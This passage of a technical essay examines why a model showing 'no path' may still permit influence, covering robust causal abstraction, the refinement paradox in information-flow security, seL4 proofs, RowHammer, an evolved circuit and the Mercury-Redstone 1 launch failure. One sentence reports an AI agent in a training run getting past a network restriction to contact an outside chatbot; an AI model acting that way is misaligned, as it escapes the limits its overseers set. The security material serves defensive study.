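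Felekis and colleagues choose the set using the 2-Wasserstein distance. This distance can be pictured as a measure of the work needed to reshape one heap of sand into another, where each heap is a distribution. Moving an amount p of sand over a distance x adds p times x² to the total, and the 2-Wasserstein distance is the square root of the smallest possible total. A Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains every distribution within distance ε of a central one. They place one ball around the observed noise of the low-level model and another around that of the high-level model, and pair every distribution in one with every distribution in the other.

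They then look for the linear abstraction map, written as a matrix K, that solves

min over K, max over ρ in the balls, of E_i[e_K(ρ, i)]

where ρ is a pair of environments, e_K(ρ, i) is the abstraction error for the map K, and E_i is the average over interventions. The algorithm first estimates the noise in each sample by subtracting what the equations predict from the observed value. It then alternates between two steps. One shifts the noise samples, within the limit that the radius sets, so as to increase the error. The other adjusts K to reduce it.

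The error is thus a worst case over noise but an average over interventions. The definition also allows a worst case over interventions, but Felekis and colleagues choose the average because it is more practical to compute. For a protected variable this is a serious compromise, since one harmful intervention among a thousand harmless ones would again have little effect on the result.

The paper proves two guarantees. The first is that if extreme noise values are sufficiently rare, a ball with a large enough radius contains the true noise distribution with high probability. The required radius shrinks slowly as the number of samples N grows. For models with d > 2 variables, it is proportional to N^(−1/d), so with four variables, halving it takes 16 times as many samples. This guarantee covers only the distribution that produced the samples, so if conditions change later, the new distribution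 may lie outside the ball.

The second guarantee limits the error of any map K within the balls:

worst-case error ≤ E_i[(r_h + ‖Z_i‖ + r_ℓ ‖K‖)²]

Here Z_i is the mismatch between the two models on the original samples under intervention i, and ‖Z_i‖ is its overall size. The terms r_ℓ and r_h are the radii of the low-level and high-level balls, each multiplied by √N. ‖K‖ is the largest factor by which K can stretch a vector. For the mean of four zones this factor is 1/2, so low-level noise of a given size can shift T by at most half as much. The bound helps judge how accurately the high-level model predicts T, but it doesn't guarantee that the stock is safe, because (20, 20, 20, 20) and (10, 10, 10, 50) have the same mean.

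### Results on shifted data

Felekis and colleagues compared their method with several others, including a version of it with a radius of zero. Two of their tests used data simulated from medical models. One model describes smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer, and its abstraction leaves out the tar. The other describes lung cancer diagnosis with six variables, which its abstraction reduces to three. The researchers also used measurements from battery manufacturing and coloured images of digits. To simulate a change of conditions, they added random noise to the test data.

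The table gives average errors. The scales differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Test | Radius zero | Radius from the first guarantee | Another radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, original data | 1.25 | 2.67 | 1.74 (radius 2) |
| Smoking, shifted data | 6.74 | 11.28 | 2.37 (radius 2) |
| Diagnosis, shifted data | 64.73 | 61.86 | 25.79 (radius 2) |
| Batteries, shifted data | 320.2 | 297.2 | 268.4 (radius 1) |
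| Digits, shifted data | 22,200.7 | 215.0 | 48.2 (radius 20) |

Robustness slightly increases the error when nothing changes, as the first row shows, but a well-chosen radius can greatly reduce it when something does. The improvement is largest for the images. When Felekis and colleagues rotated the digits by 90 degrees, the relative error was about 3,586% with a radius of zero and 31% with the best radius. The improvement is modest for the batteries, where the standard deviations are between about 140 and 170.

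The radius based on their theory performed less well. On the shifted smoking data, it did worse than a radius of zero, which gives no protection. The same happened on the diagnosis data when they deliberately matched some low-level interventions with the wrong high-level ones. The errors there were 305.5 with a radius of zero, 459.1 with the theoretical radius and 304.1 with the best one. The theoretical radius also depends on constants that they set by hand for each type of dataset. The best radius was chosen using the results of the comparison, which someone preparing for an unfamiliar change would not have.

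These figures are averages over random shifts, although the algorithm trains against the worst shift in the ball. They are evidence that the method works under typical disturbances, but they don't measure the largest error a disturbance could cause. Felekis and colleagues also say that their framework works only for linear abstraction maps. It requires a known map between low-level and high-level interventions, and causal graphs that are either known or accurately estimated. The engineers would therefore need a correct graph to use the method, but their original problem was a missing arrow in the graph.

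### What a Wasserstein ball covers in the store room

We can see what a radius means by drawing a ball around the store room's temperatures. Suppose the room has always been at (20, 20, 20, 20). To spoil the stock without changing the mean, zone 4 has to rise by more than 10 degrees while the other zones fall by more than 10 degrees in total. The cheapest way is to spread the fall evenly, at 10/3 degrees each. The squared distance is then just over

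10² + 3 × (10/3)² ≈ 133.

A ball of radius r allows a total cost of r², so a distribution in the ball can put a probability of up to about r²/133 on a harmful state with the same mean.

| Radius | Largest probability of a harmful state with T = 20 | Largest probability of (10, 10, 10, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.75% | about 0.08% |
| 5 | about 19% | about 2% |
| 11.6 | 100% | about 11% |
| 34.7 | 100% | 100% |

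The last column is lower because (10, 10, 10, 50) is much further away, at a squared distance of 1,200. Unlike the total variation bound, the ball gives a useful limit for states outside the old support. With a radius of 1, the model with no arrow is wrong at T = 20 less than 1% of the time, even if nobody has ever seen the harmful states.

But that limit applies only to states within the radius. The manager can't tell from the records of a room that has always been at 20 °C whether conditions will stay within a distance of 1, or of 5. On Tuesday the room is certain to be at (10, 10, 10, 50), which only a radius of about 34.6 or more would have covered. A ball that large includes so many states that the manager could rely on very little.

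The ball in this example contains distributions over realisations of T, whereas the balls that Felekis and colleagues use contain distributions over noise. The two are nearly equivalent if nobody sets the zones and random disturbances determine each zone's temperature. They differ when the staff set all four zones, because the setting overrides the noise. Whether the staff choose (20, 20, 20, 20) or (10, 10, 10, 50) depends on the allowed interventions and their weights, and a larger ball changes neither.

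A ball over noise can cover some faults in the equations, though. Felekis and colleagues count any difference between the values given by a variable's true and estimated equations as extra noise. When the infrared lamps spoil the stock at an air temperature of 20 °C, the estimated equation gives S = 0 but the true value is 1, so the noise in S jumps from 0 to 1. A large enough ball would include this jump, but the engineers would still have to decide how large a jump to allow for in a variable whose noise had always been 0.

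### Which error to use for a protected variable

The best argument for average error is that every useful abstraction can fail when judged by its worst case. If we allow all settings of the zones between 0 and 50 °C, any model that predicts the stock from T alone has a worst-case error of 1. A model in which the stock is always sound then has the same worst-case error as one in which it is always spoiled. Even a model based on z4 fails if we allow a hot shelf in a cool zone. Average error can distinguish these models, and it is the right measure when losses add up. An insurer who covers 10,000 days of storage with an expected error of 0.001 per day can plan for about ten claims.

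A low average error is less reassuring for a protected variable. If the staff set T to 20 once a day, and each time has an independent 0.001 probability of spoiling the stock, the chance of spoiling it at least once in a year is about 31%. That probability of 0.001 is also hard to check by experiment, because even if it were correct, 1,000 trials would produce no spoiled stock about 37% of the time.

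The probability can also change because somebody has a reason to choose the harmful realisation. Suppose the company starts to reward the staff for saving fuel, and lighting the stove in zone 4 is the way to bring the display to 20 with the least fuel. The probability of (10, 10, 10, 50) could then rise from 0.001 to nearly 1 within a week, even though nobody wants to spoil the stock and neither T nor the model has changed. A worst-case error of 0 over a set that includes the stove would rule out this kind of failure, because that error doesn't depend on how often anyone uses each setting.

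Average error is an adequate measure for the heating bill, but the manager needs worst-case error for the state of the stock. No model would pass a worst-case test unless the engineers excluded some realisations from the allowed set, and for a protected variable, rarity is not a good enough reason to exclude one. If a fan usually mixes the air, the state (10, 10, 10, 50) is improbable, which justifies giving it a small weight. The engineers can exclude it only if the fan is powerful enough to make it impossible.

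## Why proofs of non-interference can fail in the implementation

Software engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a harmful state cannot occur. Computer security researchers have worked on such proofs since the 1980s, usually to show that a secret has no influence on what an outsider can observe. But many of these proofs are about a specification that leaves details open, and a programmer can fill in those details in a way that leaks the secret.

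### Non-interference and refinement

Goguen and Meseguer defined non-interference in 1982. It concerns security domains, which are groups of programs or users that the system treats alike. According to SRI, the research institute whose staff developed the theory, one domain does not interfere with another if none of the first domain's actions can influence what the second later sees.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, restate the definition using traces. A trace is the sequence of states in one possible run, and T is the set of all traces of a system. High users may see secrets and Low users may not. A system satisfies non-interference if it is deterministic and

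for every t in T there is a t′ in T with no High inputs and Low(t′) = Low(t),

where Low(t) is the part of the trace that Low users can see. If we deleted everything the High users did, the Low users would notice no difference. This is a "no influence" claim in the deterministic sense, with Low's observations as the protected variable.

Suppose zone 4 of the store room sometimes holds valuable medicine and sometimes ordinary food, and thieves must not find out which. The owner orders a lamp for the front door, specifying only that it be white or green on any given day. An electrician connects the lamp to a sensor in zone 4.

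| Zone 4 | Lamp | Under the specification | With the electrician's wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| food | white | possible | happens |
| food | green | possible | never happens |
| medicine | white | possible | never happens |
| medicine | green | possible | happens |

Refining a specification means replacing it with a more detailed system that permits no new behaviour. The wiring refines the specification because it produces only behaviour that the specification already allowed. But the specification allowed either colour whatever the room contained, so a thief could learn nothing from the colour. With the wiring, anyone who knows how the lamp works can tell from the street what zone 4 contains.

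Security researchers call this the refinement paradox. According to *A probabilistic approach to information hiding*, it is called a paradox because a desirable property is lost in a step that ought to preserve it. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and a programmer refines it into one that always outputs the secret. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison et al., 2023) gives a more realistic case. If the specification of a random-number generator requires only that it return an integer, a program that returns a secret integer meets the specification.

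### Why safety properties survive refinement

"The lamp is never red" is an ordinary safety property. We can check it one trace at a time, so we can represent it by the set P of acceptable traces. A system T satisfies it if T ⊆ P. Refining T to T′ can only remove traces, so T′ ⊆ T ⊆ P, and T′ satisfies the property too.

We can't check secrecy one trace at a time. A green lamp on a medicine day reveals the secret if the lamp couldn't also have been green on a food day, and is harmless otherwise. Clarkson and Schneider call a condition on the whole set of traces a hyperproperty. A hyperproperty **H** is a set of sets of traces, and a set of traces T satisfies it if T ∈ **H**. A subset of T need not satisfy **H**, even if T does.

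In the example, the policy is that the possible colours must be the same for food and medicine. T contains all four rows of the table and satisfies the policy. The electrician's T′ contains only two of the rows and violates it. The wiring caused the violation by removing harmless behaviour that had kept thieves uncertain, not by adding bad behaviour.

Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves exactly those hyperproperties that are closed under subsets, meaning that if a system satisfies one, so does any system made up of a subset of its traces. Many conditions unrelated to secrecy are not closed in this way, such as their example of a limit on the mean response time over all runs. Suppose the limit is 1 second and a system has nine runs that take 0.5 seconds and one that takes 5. The mean is 0.95 seconds, but a refinement that keeps only the slow run has a mean of 5. Refinement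 would preserve a limit on the response time of each run. Similarly, it preserves a limit on worst-case abstraction error but can break a limit on the average error.

### The paradox in a causal model

The specification can be written as a high-level causal model in which M is the contents of zone 4 and L is the colour of the lamp. The obvious equation is L = N, where N is an exogenous variable that can be white or green, so no arrow runs from M to L. In the low-level model, however, L is green if M is medicine and white if M is food. The high-level model therefore treats a function of the secret, M, as independent noise.

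The commuting condition detects this mistake, although refinement does not. On a day when the room holds food and the lamp is white, N is white in the corresponding high-level context. If somebody then replaces the food with medicine, the lamp turns green in the low-level model. In the high-level model, N stays white because an intervention on M does not change the context. The results differ, so the high-level model is not an abstraction of the low-level one, and the second of the five premises fails.

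A refinement check compares only which outcomes are possible. The wiring passes because the specification permits a green lamp on a medicine day, which would require N to be green. In effect, the check lets us choose a new value of N after the intervention.

The specification did not require N to be independent of M. It allowed either colour and gave no rule for choosing between them. The modeller added the independence by treating "either colour" as independent noise. If the specification had required the lamp to follow a fair coin toss independent of the contents, the electrician's wiring would have violated it. As in Xia and Bareinboim's insurance example, the graph needs an extra arrow, here from contents to colour.

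In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean argues that nondeducibility, an earlier security definition, describes information sharing rather than information flow. He also finds that a proper treatment of causal factors has to include the program as an explicit input to the system. If we likewise make the lamp's wiring a variable, the graph has an arrow from contents to lamp from the start. For wirings where the contents don't affect the lamp, that arrow represents no influence, much like the arrow from heater 1 to zone 4 while the flap is shut.

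The open choice can also be left to a person. A night guard who picks the colour each evening could use it to signal to an accomplice, without any programming error and without breaking the specification. *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* describes such a "mole" and credits Roscoe with observing that conditions based on sequences of actions fail to detect one.

### Remedies and their costs

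One remedy is to write a specification that leaves no choice visible to Low users. Observational determinism, which Clarkson and Schneider discuss, requires any two traces that look alike to Low users at the start to look alike throughout. Refinement preserves this condition because it only removes traces, which cannot create a new pair that violates it. The condition is also easier to prove than most hyperproperties because two traces are always enough to show a violation. An engineer can run two copies of the system side by side and prove an ordinary safety property of the pair.

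However, the condition also forbids harmless randomness. A lamp that is always green passes, but one set by a fair coin toss fails, even though it reveals nothing. Clarkson and Schneider point out that visible choices can be reasonable, for example when a scheduler picks the next program to run without using any secret.

Another remedy is to restrict which refinements engineers may use. The electrician could fix the lamp at green for both kinds of contents, but could not remove green for food alone. Mantel (2001) studied how to preserve information-flow properties under refinement, so that developers who establish a property in one phase need not check it again in the next. *On Compositional Information Flow Aware Refinement* (Baumann, Dam and colleagues, 2021) requires that no step give an observer knowledge that was not already available in the abstract model. Engineers must then check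 what an observer could learn at every step, as well as whether the program behaves correctly. *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II* (Kammüller, 2024) still describes refining secure information flow as an old and difficult task.

Baumann and colleagues also consider a kind of refinement that can leak secrets even when the specification is deterministic. A detailed model can add variables, such as elapsed time, that an observer may be able to use to tell two secrets apart. Suppose a customer orders crates of food, and the staff take longer to deliver them on days when they are also handling medicine. The specification lists only the crates that each customer receives, and the list is the same on both kinds of day, but a customer who times the deliveries can still learn what is in zone 4. Adding time to the model fixes this but greatly complicates the proof.

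### The information-flow proof for seL4

The seL4 microkernel is a practical example of these remedies. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls memory, communication and access to the processor. In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues published *seL4*, which gives a machine-checked proof that the microkernel can keep programs in separate partitions from learning each other's secrets. They believed it was the first complete proof of this kind for the implementation of a general-purpose microkernel.

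Murray and colleagues define their version of non-interference by comparing two possible states of the whole system. For any partition p and number of steps n, the two states must agree on p, on the scheduler and on every partition that the policy allows to send information to p during those steps. They may differ in everything else, including other partitions' secrets. Non-interference requires the contents of p to be the same after n steps from either state. Murray and colleagues describe the second state as a counterfactual version of the first, so the theorem is about influence and not merely correlation.

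Murray and colleagues proved this for an abstract specification of 4,970 lines. An earlier proof, which took about 25 person-years, had shown that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C refine that specification. To extend the security result to the C code, they used a definition of security that refinement preserves and that allows no nondeterminism visible to users. They estimate that proving the result for the specification took about a tenth of the effort of proving it directly for the C code.

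The specification did contain such choices. In several places, the kernel used data in the C program's memory to make a decision that users could see. The specification left that data out, so the decision looked arbitrary at the higher level. Each of these decisions could leak information in the same way as the lamp. Murray and colleagues added detail to the specification until no arbitrary choices were visible to users, and then repaired the earlier proofs. This took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months, nearly as much as the 26 they spent on the security proof.

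The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Someone has configured the partitions correctly and disabled every device interrupt except the timer's.
- No partition can destroy a communication channel to another, because the destruction would itself send a signal in both directions.
- The compiler, the hardware, 450 lines of assembly code and the start-up code behave as the model assumes.
- Devices do not access memory directly, and partitions do not communicate through external devices.
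- The system has a single processor.

Murray and colleagues think errors in the logic are not a concern in practice, because a computer has checked every step. Most of the remaining doubt is therefore about the assumptions. The hardware assumption covers a great deal, including that using one memory cell never disturbs its neighbours. It could fail, they say, if engineers moved seL4 to a processor with extra registers (small storage locations inside the processor) and forgot to clear them when the system switches partitions. Programs could then pass secrets through those registers, yet the proof might still hold, because the kernel never reads them and the model doesn't contain them. The infrared lamps in the store room caused the same kind of failure.

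The model also leaves out time, except for the ticks of the timer. Murray and colleagues wrote that their theorem did not exclude timing channels, and that seL4 certainly had some. For example, a partition could overrun its turn by making a kernel request just before the turn ended. They argued that nobody could fully remove such channels on ordinary modern hardware, and that the best option was to reduce how much information the channels could carry.

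### Adding time to the proof

Processors keep recently used data in fast memory called a cache, so a program's speed can depend on what another program did before it. The standard description of a processor's instructions leaves out such details. Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019) acknowledge in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* that the seL4 verification does not model time, so it cannot support any claim about timing channels.

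In *Time Protection* (2018), Ge, Yarom and colleagues proposed that an operating system should prevent these channels just as it already prevents unauthorised access to memory. The system would divide some of the hardware's hidden state between domains, reset the rest whenever it switched domains, and make each switch take a fixed time. They built this into a version of seL4. According to Buckley and colleagues, it worked largely as intended on x86 and Arm processors, but those processors contained some state that no available instruction could reset.

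Researchers later added a suitable reset instruction, fence.t, to a RISC-V processor. Buckley and colleagues used it to test one channel with 100,000 samples. They measured a channel capacity of 9.6 thousandths of a bit when two domains shared a copy of the kernel. With separate copies, the capacity fell to 0.1 thousandths, no more than they would expect from sampling error. Such a test can show that a known channel has closed, but it can't rule out unmeasured channels.

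The order in which a processor accesses memory affects timing, but manufacturers leave it unspecified so that they can improve their designs. Buckley and colleagues therefore could not base their proof on a deterministic specification. Their proof instead covers every sequence of accesses within a set of touched addresses, which contains every memory location that a domain might access. Similarly, an engineer could prove that the stock in the store room stays sound in every well-mixed state, without predicting which state will occur.

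This condition survives refinement because a program that uses only some of the permitted addresses still stays within the set. But the order of accesses could depend on a secret, so Buckley and colleagues also assume that the order depends only on hardware state that the running domain is allowed to observe. This assumption turns the independence that the lamp's modeller took for granted into an explicit, checkable requirement on the hardware.

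They proved, with a machine-checked proof, that no secret reaches the hidden state another domain can observe while running, if the kernel meets a strengthened security condition, keeps the addresses each domain touches in the right partition, and switches domains correctly. They also assumed that the hardware meets their stated requirements. Their work covered a single processor core and complete isolation between domains, and they had made little progress on repairing the refinement proofs that would connect the result to seL4's C code.

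The analysis also exposed a flaw in an earlier defence. Ge and colleagues had tried to put shared kernel data into a known cache state by reading all of it at every switch. Buckley and colleagues concluded that no sequence of ordinary memory accesses can reliably do this without knowledge of the cache's replacement policy, which determines what data is discarded. They now believe that seL4 can avoid the problem by accessing the small amount of shared data in the same order every time.

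Hardware support has since become more practical. *fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) extended the reset instruction to a faster kind of processor that executes instructions out of order, with a performance overhead of 1.0%. But *Time Protection*, the project page of Trustworthy Systems, which develops these methods, still describes complete protection as impossible on present hardware.

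Work on the proof stopped when its funding ran out and restarted in January 2025. Later that year, in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, Liang (2025) asked how to show that a C program stays within a partition, given that a Haskell program with the same behaviour does. This has to be shown separately because two programs can produce the same results while using different memory. Liang demonstrated a method on a small part of the kernel and argued that it could extend to the rest.

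Sison's *Where are we with Time Protection?* (September 2026) explains why the original plan stalled. Many of seL4's existing proofs rely on an operation leaving the state unchanged, but recording which addresses the kernel touches changes the model's state even when the kernel only reads memory. After the team had repaired some of the broken proofs, more than 685 remained. The programme of the seL4 Summit (2026), where Sison spoke, attributes the latest results to a "crucial rethink" and describes the verification as ongoing.

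Sison also presented new mechanisms for one-way communication, where the policy lets domain A send messages to domain B but allows nothing to flow back. Buckley and colleagues had noted that the time A needs to send a message can depend on B's state, so sending a message can leak information from B to A. The new mechanisms are meant to prevent this leak, and Sison lists a formal proof that they do as one of the next steps.

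## Machines in which an excluded path turned out to exist

The seL4 proof depends on a model of the hardware, and hardware has effects, such as timing channels, that its usual models leave out. Other such effects have appeared in an experimental chip, in ordinary computer memory and in a rocket. In each, one part affected another even though a diagram showed no route from the first to the second.

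### Unconnected cells in an evolved circuit

Engineers usually design a circuit on paper before they build it. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) instead let an evolutionary algorithm work directly on a chip. Such an algorithm improves designs by random variation and selection. The chip was a grid of small cells that a user could rewire by loading a string of bits. Each cell computed a simple logical function of signals from its four neighbours. Thompson used a corner of 100 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure.

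The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but Thompson provided neither a clock nor any other components outside the chip. A cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, so the cells had to distinguish periods about 100,000 times longer than their own delays.

The algorithm started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and the rest came from recombining and mutating the better ones. After about 4,100 generations the best circuit had no visible faults. The experiment took two to three weeks.

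Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit was using. He first traced every chain of wires and cells that led to the output. To be cautious, he assumed that every input to a cell could affect its output, even inputs that the cell's logical function should have ignored. Only about half of the cells and wires had a path to the output.

His second method was to intervene. A program picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and measured the circuit's performance. If performance fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise, it left the clamp in place and tried another. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed, including some with no connected path to the output.

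For most of these cells, clamping did only slight damage, such as stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. But clamping the function of one cell, in the bottom right of the circuit, degraded the circuit severely, even though no neighbour used the function's result. Two active connections did pass through this cell on their way elsewhere.

The clamping test also nearly missed some of the influence. Certain cells in the top-left corner had effects too small for the program to detect one at a time, but clamping all of them made the circuit noticeably worse. Thompson had to intervene by hand and watch an oscilloscope for several minutes after each change. In Rischel and Weichwald's example, the modeller who deletes arrows one by one makes the same kind of mistake.

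Thompson did not establish how the influence travelled. He suggested that it went through the cells' power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring cells. Both also exist in ordinary digital circuits, where they do no harm. A logic gate's high-gain transistors amplify small differences until its output is close to one of two voltages, so a small disturbance usually disappears at the next gate. Designers avoid many possible arrangements of gates to keep this true, but the algorithm was not required to. It used the gates as analogue components, and their small interactions became part of how the circuit worked.

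The circuit's behavior also depended on temperature. During evolution the chip's case was at 31.2 °C, give or take 5 degrees, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43.0 °C, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output for the 1 kHz tone jumped to 5 volts for a small fraction of the time. A purely logical description of the cells doesn't include temperature, so it would predict the same behavior in all three conditions.

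Thompson also loaded the final population into a different part of the same chip. The previously best configuration scored about 7% lower there, although the cells were nominally identical. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect in that region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

In the argument from "no path" to "no influence", the high-level diagram was the wiring, which showed no path from the unconnected cells to the output. Which of the five premises failed depends on which low-level model we choose. If we choose the full physics of the chip, the digital description is an abstraction of it only for circuits that follow the designers' rules, and the evolved circuit did not. But nobody had such a model. Thompson notes that it would take coupled equations for every piece of metal and silicon in the circuit, which he considers impractical. The most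 detailed model anyone could use consisted of cells and wires, and it was incomplete.

### Memory that changes when a program reads the row next to it

No engineer would have built Thompson's circuit, but engineers design computer memory with great care, and almost every computer program relies on it. Reading one memory address should leave the data at every other address unchanged. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) calls this property memory isolation and shows that many memory chips then on sale lacked it.

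The main memory of most computers is DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The cells form rows, and the chip has to open a whole row to read anything in it. Charge leaks away, so the chip refreshes every row, typically every 64 milliseconds. Opening and closing a row changes the voltage on the wire that controls it, which makes cells in the adjacent rows leak slightly faster. If this happens often enough between two refreshes, a cell loses so much charge that the chip misreads its bit. This effect is now known as RowHammer.

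We can see why ordinary use did not reveal it by writing down a simple model with invented figures. Suppose a full cell has charge 1 and normal leakage removes 0.1 before the next refresh. Each opening of the neighbouring row removes a further amount c, so after n openings the charge is

q = 1 − 0.1 − c × n.

The chip reads the bit correctly as long as q is above 0.5. If the bit flips at 139,000 openings, c is about 0.000003. A test that opens the neighbouring row 1,000 times lowers the charge by 0.3% of its full value, so the stored bit doesn't change. Someone who looks only at bits sees no influence until n reaches the threshold, just as the stock shows no effect of z4 until it passes 30 °C.

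Kim and colleagues produced an error with as few as 139,000 accesses, and a chip can open a row more than a million times between refreshes. They tested 129 modules from the three major manufacturers and found errors in 110, or 85%. In the worst module, about one cell in 1,700 was susceptible. The modules dated from 2008 to 2014. The oldest one with errors was from 2010, and every module from 2012 and 2013 had errors. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2016) explain in *RowHammer* that chips become more vulnerable as manufacturers make the cells smaller. The claim that reading one row does not affect the others may have been adequate for the older modules, but it became false for newer ones while the programmer's model of memory stayed the same.

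The new low-level state in this case doesn't show up in the high-level variables until errors appear. Reading a row changes no data, so after 100,000 reads every bit in memory is the same as before the first. The charge in the neighbouring cells has changed, but programs have no access to it.

Mutlu and Kim stress in *RowHammer*, a later retrospective, that the flips occur at consistently predictable locations, so they are not simply random noise. The average error in ordinary use may be tiny because programs rarely open the same row 139,000 times between refreshes by accident, but a program that does so on purpose can cause the error repeatedly. Mutlu and Kim describe RowHammer as perhaps the first circuit-level fault to create a practical and widespread security vulnerability.

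The seL4 proof assumes that using one memory cell never disturbs its neighbours. If it does disturb them, the proof's completeness premise fails, and a program in one partition can change data in another even though the kernel obeys every rule in its specification. A chip designer whose low-level model includes charge would instead blame the abstraction from charge to bits, since the path always existed and the abstraction was never valid for memory rows opened so many times between refreshes.

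Kim and colleagues proposed a defence that leaves the path in place but stops it from having an effect. Each time the memory system closes a row, it also refreshes one of the neighbouring rows with a small probability. Suppose a given neighbour has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a refresh at each access. The probability that it gets none in 139,000 accesses is

(1 − 1/2,000)^139,000 ≈ 6 × 10⁻³¹.

A powerful fan would protect the store room in the same way.

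Manufacturers have since built defences into memory chips, but these have not ended the problem. In *Phoenix*, Meyer, Jattke and colleagues (2025) tested 15 modules of DDR5, a much newer generation of memory, from one major manufacturer and produced errors in all of them.

Graphics processors, which run most large AI models, have their own memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced eight bit flips in the memory of an Nvidia A6000, a professional graphics card. With a single flip, they reduced the accuracy of an image classifier from 80% to 0.1%. One flip can do this much damage because a common format stores each of a network's weights in 16 bits, five of which set the number's scale. Changing the most significant of those five turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. The card can correct isolated flips if its owner turns on error correction, but Lin and colleagues found that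 this slowed models by up to 10% and used about 6% of the memory.

### The launch of Mercury-Redstone 1

The third case involves only familiar physics. On 21 November 1960, NASA tried to launch an uncrewed Mercury capsule on a Redstone rocket. According to *MR-1*, a chapter in NASA's history of the project, the engine started on schedule, then stopped after the rocket had risen four or five inches. The rocket settled back on its fins. The escape tower, a small rocket meant to pull the capsule clear in an emergency, flew off without it. Three seconds later, the parachutes came out of the top of the capsule and fell beside the rocket.

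A report that reached NASA headquarters later that day stated that the only path to engine shutdown ran through the booster programmer, the device that ends a normal flight. Its writers therefore concluded that the programmer had malfunctioned, although they could not say how.

Within two days, engineers had a better explanation. A plug in the rocket's tail connected it to the ground equipment and pulled out once the rocket had risen about an inch. The plug had two prongs, one of which disconnected about half an inch before the other. If one prong was out while the other was still in, and the rocket had no other electrical connection to the ground, current could close a relay (an electrically operated switch) that sent the normal signal to stop the engine. On this flight the prongs disconnected 21 milliseconds apart, apparently just long enough for the relay to close.

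The order of the disconnections was part of the design, but the length of the time gap between them was new. Time magazine reported that, according to NASA's spokesmen, this was the first delay of its kind in 60 Redstone firings. NASA's engineers reasoned that ordinary Redstone missiles were lighter than the Mercury version, which had a longer tank, and so rose faster and pulled the second prong out before the relay could respond. If acceleration is constant over the first few inches, the gap is proportional to 1/√a, where a is the acceleration. A rocket that accelerates 20% less therefore has a gap about 12% longer, which is enough to close the relay if the old gap was only just too short.

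The high-level variable is whether the tail plug is connected, and the protected variable is whether the engine keeps running. "Disconnected" could mean a short gap or a long gap, which looked the same at this level. The prongs, the relay and the connection between them were all in the circuit, so the low-level model contained the path. Coverage failed because the earlier launches had validated only short gaps.

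Tests on the launch pad could not have revealed the fault, because the relay closed only when the rocket was not grounded, and the rocket was always grounded during checkout.

A second abstraction failed a moment later. The rocket had risen only four inches, but the capsule received the same engine-cutoff signal as it would at the end of a successful flight, so it carried out the normal sequence instead of the one for an aborted launch.

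NASA fixed the two problems separately. To prevent the harmful state, it used a longer ground cable that would keep the rocket electrically grounded until every plug had come out. Engineers also changed the circuit so that a cutoff signal could reach the capsule only after 130 seconds of thrust, about 10 seconds before thrust normally ended. Until then, the capsule could separate only if someone on the ground sent an abort command. This change would protect the capsule from a false cutoff signal even if something else caused the signal.

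### Sneak circuit analysis

Engineers call such a route a sneak circuit. Every component works as intended, and the fault lies in how they combine. In early 1968 NASA set up a programme to find sneak circuits in the Apollo spacecraft. Boeing's *Sneak Circuit Analysis Handbook* (1970) describes the resulting method and opens with an example much like Mercury-Redstone 1. On an unnamed launch vehicle, the tail plug comes out before another connector, and current flows backwards through the coil that switches off the engine. The order of disconnection causes the failure in this example, but not in NASA's account of the 1960 launch.

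The analysts begin with detailed circuit diagrams, which may spread one circuit over many pages. They redraw each circuit as a network tree that contains only power sources, junctions, switches, loads, diodes and connections to ground. A plug that separates in normal operation appears as a switch. They first draw every switch as closed in all its positions, so the tree includes every route current could take. They then open switches to remove combinations that cannot occur.

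This is a sensible order of work for supporting a claim that no path exists. The first tree resembles the union graph because it includes routes that are open only in some states. An analyst has to give a reason for removing a route, whereas the store-room engineers drew an arrow only when their tests had shown an effect.

A large tree still contains too many routes to examine without guidance, so analysts look for a few simple patterns around the junctions. NASA's *Sneak Circuit Analysis Guideline for Electro-Mechanical Systems* (1995) lists five. The most troublesome, which is involved in almost half of all critical sneak circuits, is shaped like an H. Two vertical lines run from power to ground, and a crossbar joins them. Depending on which switches are closed, current can flow through the crossbar in either direction, including one the designer never considered. Each pattern comes with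 a list of questions for the analyst, and the list for the H has more than 60.

The guideline also covers faults other than unexpected routes. A circuit may activate a function at the wrong time, a label may lead an operator to press the wrong switch, or an indicator may give an ambiguous or false picture of the system, as the store-room manager's display does.

By 1970 the analysts had found over 60 sneak circuits in Apollo, and the crew could avoid most of them by changing their procedures. This is evidence that the method finds real problems in a carefully designed machine, though it doesn't show how many the analysts missed. The work is slow and expensive. NASA recommends it only where the potential for a hazard is high, and warns that the diagrams must match the system as built.

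The European space standards body ECSS applies the idea more widely, to unexpected paths for mass, energy, data or logical sequences. In an example from AI development, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that an agent in a training run had got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India.

### Which paths the available models could have revealed

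| Machine | Influence missing from the diagram | New low-level state | How people found it | Premise that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved circuit | unconnected cells on the output | gates used as analogue components | clamping cells one by one | completeness |
| Computer memory | reading one row on data in the next | very many openings between refreshes | repeated access to real modules | completeness, for a model made of bits |
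| Mercury-Redstone 1 | separation of the tail plug on the engine | a gap of 21 milliseconds | investigation after the failure | coverage |

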